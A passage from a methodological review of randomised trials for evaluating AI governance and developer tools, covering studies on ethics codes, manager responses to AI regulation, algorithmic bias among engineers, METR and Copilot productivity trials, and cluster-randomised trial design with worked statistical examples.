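After the vignettes, 19 students in the experiment mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to notorious news stories might influence developers more than a code does. But the students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow the news may differ from their classmates in many ways. The idea is worth testing by showing the story to a random half of the students. The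 effect of codes themselves also remains an open question, since several studies of simulated decisions in other occupations found fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

### Telling managers about AI laws

Managers decide whether a company uses AI at all, and several experiments have tried to influence them with a short text. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, recruited 1,245 managers in healthcare, transport and retail, all at US businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read one of five texts, which gave about 250 people per group:

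- a description of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make large firms disclose how they build their AI systems and what effects those systems have
- a description of what the regulator of the manager's own industry was doing about AI
- a reminder that existing law, such as the law on negligence and employment discrimination, already applies to AI
- a description of California's new privacy law
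- a control text, which urged managers to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy but mentioned no law

Managers who read about the bill planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes over the following year than the control group, a fall of about 16% from the average of 3.4. They also assigned 3 percentage points more of their AI budget to developing a strategy, mostly taken from training employees and buying software. Because the control text raised the same ethical concerns, the estimates isolate the effect of mentioning the law.

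The reminder about existing law reduced planned adoption at least as much as the bill did. Reading the reminder did not change managers' legal obligations, so it must have had its effect by drawing attention to them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that managers may not have had existing law in mind. This suggests that part of the measured response to the bill was also a response to hearing about liability, and might have faded once managers consulted a lawyer.

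Two of the more specific conclusions are weaker. Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of the industry-regulator text on adoption, and infer that industry-specific rules deter firms less than a general law. But healthcare managers read that their regulator would examine AI products before they reached the market, while transport managers read that theirs wanted to remove barriers to innovation, so the texts differed in strictness as well as specificity. Lee and colleagues also report that the industry text increased AI budgets by about 38% among managers who named a budget of at least $10,000. They excluded smaller answers because some managers seemed to have responded in thousands of dollars. But the text could have affected which managers named at least $10,000, in which case the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

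The team later published the study as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), with more emphasis on ethics. In *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, an article for the US think tank Brookings, they explain that all four texts about law made managers attach more importance to safety, but none made them more concerned about layoffs. They describe a trade-off between ethical awareness and AI adoption, and note that they measured managers' intentions rather than their actions.

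### When concern about bias leads to more bias

A manager who decides against using AI may leave a less fair human process in place. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked roughly 500 US adults with management experience whether a company should adopt an algorithm for hiring or lending. In each case the algorithm treated men and women unequally, but less unequally than the human process it would replace.

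Each participant judged two cases. Between the two cases, a random third read an opinion article arguing that AI can never be free of bias, another third read one arguing that algorithms, though biased, may be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing. The researchers could compare each person's two answers, which removes stable differences in how much people like AI and makes the estimates more precise.

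The pessimistic article lowered recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group that read neither article to about its 39th percentile. The other article raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations. Participants who read the pessimistic article also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, which seems to explain much of their reluctance. They remained reluctant even though rejecting the algorithm meant keeping the more biased process.

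An evaluator who measured only concern about bias would have called the pessimistic article a success. The same problem arises in evaluating the New York employers' decision to give up automated hiring tools. Trials of governance interventions therefore need to measure what replaces an abandoned system.

A second experiment, also with about 500 people, varied how scientific an argument looked. Some participants read a report by a sociologist. Others read the same report with its statements repeated in mathematical notation, attributed to a physicist and typeset like a scientific paper. The scientific-looking version lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the report criticised the algorithm and raised them by 0.27 when the report favoured it. If a trial compares a polished governance tool with nothing, some of the effect may therefore come from the tool's appearance.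 Giving the control group a document that looks equally authoritative would help to separate this from the effect of the tool's content.

### Small trials of documentation tools

Experiments with tools for engineers come closer to real work, but they have been very small. Boyd's datasheet experiment, with 23 engineers, had a minimum detectable effect of about 58 percentage points, almost twice the gap Boyd observed between the groups in the share of engineers who raised an ethical issue unprompted. A more promising result is that all four engineers who suggested replacing the dataset were in the datasheet group, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if datasheets made no difference.

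Whether engineers propose replacing the dataset would be a better main outcome for a larger trial, because replacing it changes the product. If 20% of engineers with a datasheet and 5% of those without one would propose it, a trial would need about 70 engineers per group, a size that a university laboratory could manage.

Bhat and colleagues' laboratory study of their documentation program had only 16 participants. A study of this size can reveal how people use such a program and where it confuses them, but it can hardly establish an effect. For example, if four of eight people without a tool considered ethical risks, the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5% level even if all eight people with the tool did so.

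In larger trials with practitioners, the way an intervention is delivered can affect the results. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) describes an experiment in which 130 mid-level managers at a large consulting firm evaluated research briefs that junior analysts had prepared with or without GPT. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to two classrooms and told only one classroom which brief involved GPT. Random assignment makes the people in the two rooms similar, but a trainer's offhand remark or an outspoken sceptic could still influence everyone in one room. With only two rooms, such an influence is hard to distinguish from an effect of disclosure. Giving each manager the information privately, on a screen, would avoid this problem.

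### Building an algorithm under four conditions

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers each develop an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical information found in a job application. Roughly four in five were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The others were freelancers hired through an online platform, with a median of about three years' experience.

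The data came from an international OECD survey that tests adults' skills. Each engineer received a sample to train an algorithm, then used it to predict the scores of 20,000 people outside the sample. The researchers knew those people's true scores, so they could measure every error. They also asked for predictions about pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. They randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions, which differed in what the engineers were given.

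| Condition | Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short, plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

The unrepresentative data imitated a common problem in industry, where engineers train models on whatever data is convenient and then apply them to everybody. In their public registration of the trial, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the data as a sample with realistic selection bias against women.

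The researchers assigned engineers to conditions, so the sample size that matters for comparing the conditions is the number of engineers, about 100 in each, rather than the 8.2 million predictions their algorithms made. Each engineer's 20,000 predictions come from the same algorithm and share its mistakes. With this many engineers, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.4 standard deviations of whatever score the researchers give each algorithm, and they could easily miss a smaller effect. The registration leaves the field for the minimum detectable effect blank. It also gives a planned total of 464 programmers, including 200 freelancers, but the researchers hired only 60 freelancers, who had to be paid, unlike the students, who did the task as homework.

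Better data reduced bias the most. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms, although many people blame algorithmic bias on programmers' attitudes or demographics. The comparison between engineers is weaker than the one between datasets, because researchers can randomly assign a dataset but not an engineer's gender.

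### Why the reminder improved accuracy but not fairness

The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. In statistics, bias is the average error in a particular direction, and variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Apart from unavoidable noise,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and different engineers' algorithms give her 250 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and reduces the standard deviation to 15, the average squared error falls by about a third, to 10² + 15² = 325, but the algorithms still underrate her by 10 points on average.

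The researchers registered accuracy as the primary outcome and planned to use it to compare bias. On that measure alone, the reminder would look like a cheap remedy for discrimination. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua wrote with Matz the same year, cites this experiment as evidence that reminders are among the most effective ways to encourage engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer. That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding about variance, unless fairness includes making fewer random errors about everyone. A company that wants to reduce discrimination should measure errors separately for each group and check their direction.

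### Why the guidance backfired

Engineers who understood the guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the algorithms in the guidance condition were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Everyone in the guidance condition also received the reminder, so comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of the technical paper.

Although the trial was randomised, the engineers themselves determined who followed the guidance, which reintroduces selection bias. Those who understood a paper on sampling corrections were probably better statisticians and might have built less biased algorithms anyway. The trial therefore does not show that the guidance works for anyone who follows it.

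When only some practitioners take up an intervention, evaluators often divide the average effect of being offered it by the share who take it up. This assumes that the offer has no effect on the others, which looks doubtful here. For example, guidance might lower a measure of error by 10 points for the 30% of engineers who apply it correctly, but raise it by 6 points for the other 70%, who waste time on it or apply it badly. The average change would be 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 6 = +1.2 points. Dividing by 0.3 would give an estimated increase of 4 points for the engineers who apply the guidance correctly, when it actually lowers their error by 10 points.

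A better experiment would give some engineers the paper and others working code that applies the same correction. If the code reduced bias and the paper did not, the method would be effective but hard to implement from the paper.

### Effort, incentives and shared homework

About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers with representative data worked longer on their algorithms and responded more strongly to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues could investigate this because they also randomised the rewards within each condition. Each student was given one of two accuracy thresholds for passing the assignment and offered one of two amounts of extra credit for doing better. The researchers interpret the result as complementarity, meaning that an extra hour of work is worth more when the data are good.

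This kind of layered design is efficient for estimating the average effect of each factor, because every student contributes to several comparisons, but much less efficient for testing whether one factor changes the effect of another. When each factor has two equally common levels, estimating such an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes about four times as many people. The one-third figure is therefore less certain than the finding that better data reduced bias.

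The bootcamp created a risk of contamination, which occurs when an intervention reaches the control group. A student with unrepresentative data might borrow a classmate's code or hear about the reminder from another student. Cowgill and colleagues adapted the design to deal with cheating and contamination. Freelancers hired separately are much less likely to know each other, so they provide a useful check on the classroom results. However, with 60 people divided among four conditions, this check can detect only large discrepancies.

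The experiment produced suggestive evidence that mixed-gender teams might make more accurate predictions. Two men's algorithms tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions did little to cancel those errors out. Averaging across genders cancelled more of them. But the researchers only simulated these teams, by averaging predictions from algorithms that people had built separately. Real colleagues argue and copy each other, and one of them often has the final say, so a mixed team might not produce the average of what its members would have built alone.

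### Which findings should hold in ordinary work

Participants in these experiments made their decisions alone, usually in a short session or a single assignment. None had a manager who could overrule them or a product release that their decisions could delay. These conditions matter much more for some findings than for others.

The effect of better data should carry over well from the experiment to companies, because a larger team working to a deadline has the same faulty information if its training sample misrepresents a group of people. The size of the benefit could differ, however. A company's engineers might notice the problem and collect more data, which the participants could not do, or they might be too hurried to look. The additional effort is harder to predict, since course credit motivated the students, while salaried engineers divide their time among many tasks.

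The experiment also gives good reason to doubt that sending engineers a technical paper will reduce bias. Participants had strong incentives to produce accurate algorithms, and most still did not follow the advice. But a company has options that the experiment did not test, such as assigning the correction to a specialist. Reminders might be less effective at work than in the experiment, because people stop noticing a message they see every week.

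Experiments on codes of ethics are limited more seriously by their conditions than by their size. A code can help an engineer refuse an improper instruction by pointing to a rule that the company has accepted, and colleagues can cite the same rule to support the refusal. Participants who answer vignettes alone have nobody to refuse, so even if an experiment with thousands of them found no difference between the groups, it would not have tested this use of a code.

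The surveys of managers support the conclusion that drawing attention to legal liability or to unavoidable bias makes some managers less willing to adopt AI. The behaviour of New York employers makes this more credible. The 16% figure is much less useful for predicting the size of an actual law's effect, because companies would take months to respond, during which they would consult lawyers and watch their competitors.

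Experiments on individuals can still help researchers decide what to test in working teams, where each trial costs far more. For example, they could compare several versions of a warning about training data and take only the most effective one to a company. A warning that has no effect on 400 engineers with time to read it will probably have little effect on busy ones. That reasoning fails for interventions that depend on other people, such as a rule that lets a reviewer block a release, and researchers would have to test those in teams from the start.

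## Randomised trials in working software teams

The best-documented randomised trials in working software teams tested AI coding assistants, not governance interventions, but a trial of a safety review or a documentation rule in the same teams will face the same obstacles. Engineers may refuse to take part or ignore the group they were assigned to, and the company may lose patience before the researchers have an answer.

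### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

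Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not bias the comparison. Fixing the list of tasks in advance kept developers with AI from splitting one job into three, which would have raised the count of finished jobs without any more work getting done. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, and a raw comparison of averages showed them taking 34% longer. After using the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

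The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. By that estimate, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it, but the trial's result implies 119. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns the tools of early 2025 and people who knew their code unusually well. The gap between the time participants thought they had saved and the measured effect is of more lasting interest. Many evaluations of responsible-AI tools rely on what participants say afterwards, and in this trial that method would have got the direction of the effect wrong. These participants were experts judging how long their own work took. Engineers have much less chance of noticing whether a safety review prevented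 a failure, because they have no failure to observe.

### Why METR distrusted its second trial

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR was mainly worried about bias in the estimates.

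Recruitment was the first problem. By late 2025, many developers used AI agents (programs that carry out whole coding tasks by themselves), and more of them said they would not do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay out of the trial.

Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but the trial finds no saving if the developer withholds the long task.

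Developers who refuse to join or withhold tasks do so before randomisation, so the comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair. But it leaves out the work for which AI makes the most difference, which weakens external validity. METR could not have found this problem in the trial's own data and learned of it by asking the developers.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of theirs. Such dropout damages internal validity. If developers mostly gave up on long tasks, the average time for work without AI would be too low, and the time saved by using AI would look too small.

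Time became harder to record because a developer who sets an agent to work on one task often turns to another while waiting, which makes it unclear how many minutes to count for the first. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slow, but counting only the minutes of attention would not measure the time needed to deliver the work.

| Problem in the second trial | Likely error in the estimated time saving |
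|---|---|
| AI enthusiasts declined to take part | Too small |
| Developers withheld tasks suited to AI | Too small |
| Developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | Probably too small |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because more people and tasks stayed out |
| Developers ran several agents at once | Could go either way |
| The quality of finished work differed with and without AI | Could go either way |

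METR concluded that the results were probably a lower bound on the true saving for these developers. Refusal and withholding seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but METR expected the problem to grow as AI improved. It judged from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and lower pay a secondary one. This is plausible, but METR cut the pay while the tools were improving, so it cannot say exactly how much each contributed.

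### When teams refuse to give up a safeguard

To test whether a safety review it already requires before every release works, a company would have to let a random half of its teams release without one. The teams that depend most on the review would probably object. If the company excused them, the trial would cover only teams that benefit little from the review, and its estimate of the review's effect would be too low, as in METR's second trial.

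A trial of a new review can instead overstate the benefit, because the teams that volunteer may already care more about safety. Evaluators have to find out who refused and why, since refusals don't always lead a trial to understate the benefit.

Staff may also be right to refuse to give up a safeguard. If a review could realistically prevent serious harm, no company should drop it from its riskiest releases for an experiment. Trials are much easier to justify before a safeguard becomes routine, while nobody depends on it and its benefits are in doubt. METR's experience suggests that this period can be short. Its first trial recruited people who were willing to work without AI, but within a year many were unwilling to do so.

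A problem like task selection could also arise if team leaders chose which projects to enter, since they might keep out the riskiest ones, where the review would matter most. Enrolling every project on the company's release calendar would prevent much of this.

A trial of safety reviews should follow every project that entered it and treat cancellation as an outcome, not as a gap in the data like a developer's abandoned task. A team that cancels a release after a review may have done what the review was for. An evaluator who counted failures only among released models would miss this, and would also miss what was lost by cancelling releases that would have been harmless.

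### What METR has tried since

METR listed six options. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks but make refusals more common and the results less precise. The other three options were to study usage data, ask better survey questions and test AI agents on their own. These three don't require people to work without AI, so they don't directly measure what AI adds to people's work.

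Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the value of their work and how much faster it made them. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question's wording, and 3 times the speed. METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered with. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs.

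The size of these reported gains is open to doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The median respondent also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown, though the two groups did different kinds of work.

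METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. It also says that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Trials of a safeguard could become more expensive too if engineers build their routines around it.

In METR's newest design, no one has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had the same task, to make a model-training script run faster, and eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

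With a single set task, participants can't withhold the tasks they would hate to do by hand, and they have less reason to refuse when both options are good tools. But the pilot estimates only one model's advantage over another on one task, and a different task might give a different figure. A company could use the same approach to compare a more thorough safety review with its existing one, which would serve as an active control, though it would learn only whether the extra work is worthwhile.

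### How companies randomised thousands of developers

METR had to persuade volunteers, but an employer can decide who gets a software licence. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials of GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code, at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide whether and how widely to adopt the tool. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge.

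| | Microsoft | Accenture | Anonymous manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| What chance decided | Which people and teams got access | Which people got access | When each team got access |
| Longest head start for those with access | About 8 months | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| Change in pull requests among users (standard error) | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) |

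The cleaned data covered 4,867 developers. Cui and colleagues combined the three estimates and found that Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26% among developers who used it because they had been offered it. The standard error was 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

That is a wide range for nearly 5,000 people, and low take-up is one reason. In the first two weeks of the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company ended the trial early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted one. The two groups therefore differed substantially for only a couple of months. Output also varied widely, and in most weeks the typical developer completed no pull requests. Serious AI incidents are far rarer than pull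 requests, so a governance trial would need either many more teams or a better measure than incident counts.

Microsoft developers who ignored the emails remained in the trial data, unlike METR developers who stayed out of the trial because they disliked its terms. Cui and colleagues could therefore also estimate the effect of being offered Copilot, whether or not people used it. At Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups gained access, they estimated that the offer raised pull requests by 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the trials could not rule out no effect. The effect of the offer is more relevant to a company considering a voluntary safety tool. The effect on users matters more if the company can make the tool compulsory, although people who have to use it may benefit less than those who chose to.

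The number of pull requests is a less convincing outcome than METR's. It comes straight from company records, so nobody has to report their hours, but Copilot could change how developers divide their work into pull requests without increasing how much they do. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a higher share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is reassuring about quality. At Accenture, the share of code builds that succeeded fell. A governance trial could use similar records of release approvals or fixed bugs, but it would be similarly unclear whether more approvals meant better decisions or only more paperwork.

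These trials also depended on the host companies' priorities. Managers' willingness to make the control group wait partly determined how long each trial lasted, and it explains why the manufacturer randomised only the order in which teams got access. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial in April 2023, when it announced 19,000 layoffs and dismissed 42% of the participants. Microsoft therefore did not keep complete records of who used Copilot. Cui and colleagues still analysed the 204 developers who remained and estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this result lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

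Large employers can clearly run randomised trials with their engineers, but they have less reason to run them on safeguards. Unlike findings about Copilot, evidence that a safety review works would strengthen the case for delaying releases, and evidence that it fails could embarrass the company or help someone suing it.

### Treatments that change during a trial

Researchers who run such trials rarely publish the practical difficulties, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025 for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026). The interviewees' studies measured how access to an AI language model changes people's performance, often in biology, and had a median of 110 participants. Most interviewees worked at universities or independent research institutions.

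One difficulty is that the treatment may change during the trial. An interviewee planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a commercial model had begun to refuse more requests. The company had updated it, and the earlier version was no longer available. In a three-month study, early and late participants might receive different versions of the tool.

The damage this does depends on who gets the update and when. If every participant with access gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result is the effect of a changing product over a particular period. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the researcher is averaging over two treatments, perhaps without knowing it.

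Governance interventions change as well, usually because somebody is trying to improve them. Those running a safety review may add questions after an incident, and reviewers become quicker and more perceptive with practice. If the review uses an AI model to search for problems, the provider may update the model without notice. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted providers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. An evaluator of a safety review could freeze the checklist for a few months, or at least record which version each team used. Freezing it for longer could be irresponsible if the reviewers discover a serious gap.

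### Safeguards that spread to the control group

Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can use a language model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees therefore expected much more cheating in studies of language models. METR found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings from its first trial, and ten people in Microsoft's control group obtained Copilot before the company lifted the restriction. Those numbers are small enough to do little harm to the results, but the Microsoft trial ended early because many more people wanted access.

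A safety review would spread even more easily because its content is mostly knowledge. A control team could copy the checklist, and a reviewer who worked with both groups would find it hard to ignore a fault in a control team's work that the review requires treated teams to fix. Suppose the review reduces failures from 10 to 6 per 100 releases. If a quarter of the control teams copy it completely, the control group will average 9 failures, and the measured reduction will be 3 instead of the true 4.

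Contamination can also come from a real benefit. If a team under review fixes a fault in code shared across the company, the control teams' products become safer too. The difference between groups then understates the company's gain, and an evaluator who reported only that difference might advise the company to drop a worthwhile safeguard.

Interviewees suggested monitoring what the control group uses, keeping the groups physically apart, issuing restricted laptops and offering an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty would suit a governance trial well, since most people who borrow a colleague's checklist mean no harm and would probably admit it. Restricted laptops would not stop colleagues from discussing the intervention over lunch. Choosing teams that seldom work together would do more to prevent this, although such teams may also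 build very different products.

### Knowing which group you are in

Unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial, people who use an AI system know that they are using it, and their expectations can affect how hard they work and what they attempt. In METR's first trial, for example, some developers said the experiment had led them to use AI more than they normally would. Those developers slowed down about as much as the others, so the extra use probably did not cause the main result.

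Teams will always know they are undergoing a safety review, and part of its effect may come from that knowledge. Engineers who expect questions about their training data may check it more carefully beforehand. Paskov and colleagues observe that researchers must decide whether to treat expectations as a distortion or as part of the effect. In a safety review, the expectation of being checked is part of the effect, because it will continue for as long as the reviews do. Having researchers present to take notes distorts the results, since they will leave when the trial ends.

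The people who judge the results don't need to know which teams had the review. A company could ask outside testers to look for faults in models from both groups without telling them which group each model came from. These testers would be much more reliable than reviewers grading the effects of their own advice.

### Who controls access and results

Only one of the 16 people Paskov and colleagues interviewed worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach others. Of the 16 studies they discussed, nine had been published, four were under review and three would probably never be, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that companies' published summaries often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a study found no effect because the tool failed or because the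 test was too short.

Selective publication can make useless safeguards look effective. Suppose companies test many useless safeguards, each time with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and publish a result only when the safeguard appears to help. About half of the trials would be published, and these would show an average improvement of 8 points. Registering every trial publicly before it starts would let outsiders count the missing results. The Copilot trials were not registered in advance. Demirer emphasised in an article from the business school MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the trials, while the academics analysed the data. Two of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot. The team published the unfavourable Accenture result, which is a good sign, but readers still depend on the companies for the data.

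METR's study of Anthropic, which was not a randomised trial, shows how much an outside evaluator can learn when a company cooperates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so readers have good reason to want the underlying evidence.

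METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, say whether its findings depended significantly on that material, and freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

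A governance trial inside an AI company would need at least as much. The company has legitimate reasons to conceal an unreleased model or an unfixed security flaw, but it seldom needs to conceal how many teams took part, how many dropped out or what the average effect was. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, though researchers who depend on a company for access may not be able to insist on one. They have the most bargaining power before the trial starts, when the company still wants their help and nobody knows whether it will like the result.

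## Designing a trial when the unit is a team

Consider a company that wants to know whether a mandatory risk review before each release would reduce serious defects in its software. It has 40 teams of eight people. The review is new, so no team has to give up a safeguard, and the company enrols every team, which avoids the selective participation that troubled METR's second trial. Each person is responsible for one component of the team's product, and outside testers score every component for serious defects. (The accidents that such defects might cause are too rare to compare across 40 teams.)

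### Why the company has to assign whole teams

The company should run a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, so that 20 teams get the review and 20 do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to match the unit of randomisation to the way effects spread. Randomising the 320 people individually would give the largest sample, but each team releases one product, and a reviewer cannot hold back half of it. Even if reviewers questioned only four members of each team, those four would tell the others what to fix, and the difference between the two halves would shrink.

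Assigning individuals can be reasonable when a tool acts on one person's work at a time. In July 2023 Google switched on AutoCommenter, an AI tool that comments on coding practices during code review, for about half of its developers, chosen by the last digits of a scrambled version of their email addresses. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in how long reviews took, but a slight improvement in coding speed. But a code review involves at least two people, so a treated author's tidier code may have saved time for a reviewer in the control group.

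Teams can affect each other too. If groups of four teams share code, the company might have to assign 10 departments instead of 40 teams. That would reduce contamination but leave far fewer independent units.

### How assigning teams reduces the effective sample

Eight people who share a manager, a deadline and a codebase tend to produce components of similar quality. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between teams. If ρ is 0, scores from eight teammates provide as much information as scores from eight people on different teams. If ρ is 1, all of a team's components have the same score, so testing a second one adds no information.

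For a team of m people whose scores each have variance σ², the variance of the team's average is

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

For m unrelated people it would be σ²/m. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With teams of eight and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the 320 people provide about as much information as 320 / 2.4 = 133 independent people. The minimum detectable effect grows with the square root of the design effect. With 160 independent people in each group, it would be 2.8 × √(1/160 + 1/160) = 0.31 standard deviations, but with these teams it is 0.31 × √2.4, or about 0.49. An effect of that size would make a typical component from a reviewed team better than about 69% of the components in the control group.

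| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 320 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 237 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 188 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 133 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 71 | 0.66 |

The company can estimate ρ from its past releases. If ρ is 0.2, doubling every team to 16 people would reduce the minimum detectable effect only to 0.44, while doubling the number of teams would reduce it to 0.34. With 40 teams, the minimum detectable effect would stay above about 0.40 however large the teams were.

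Analysing the 320 scores as if they were independent would exaggerate the trial's precision. If the review had no effect, that analysis would still find a statistically significant one about 21% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A simple remedy is to average the scores within each team and compare the 20 team averages in one group with the 20 in the other.

When researchers have no better information, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The company's trial would miss effects of that size roughly 35% to 60% of the time. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need about 60 teams at the 5% significance threshold, and about 100 at the 0.5% threshold that the guidelines set for new causal claims.

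### What a handful of teams can prove

These formulas rely on approximations that become unreliable when there are few teams. Randomisation inference avoids those approximations by using the random assignment to calculate how likely a result at least as extreme would be if the intervention had no effect.

Suppose that only six teams take part and the lottery gives the review to three. Their products have 2, 3 and 4 serious defects, while the other teams' products have 5, 7 and 9. The evaluator first assumes that the review had no effect on any team. Each team would then have had the same number of defects under any allocation, so the evaluator can calculate the difference between the groups for all 20 ways of choosing three teams from six. The actual allocation gives the largest possible difference in favour of the review, and the reverse allocation gives an equally large difference against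 it. The two-sided p-value is the share of allocations with a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction, which is 2/20 = 0.10.

No result from six teams could be stronger than this, even if the review eliminated defects completely.

| Teams, split equally | Possible allocations | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 |
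| 12 | 924 | 0.002 |
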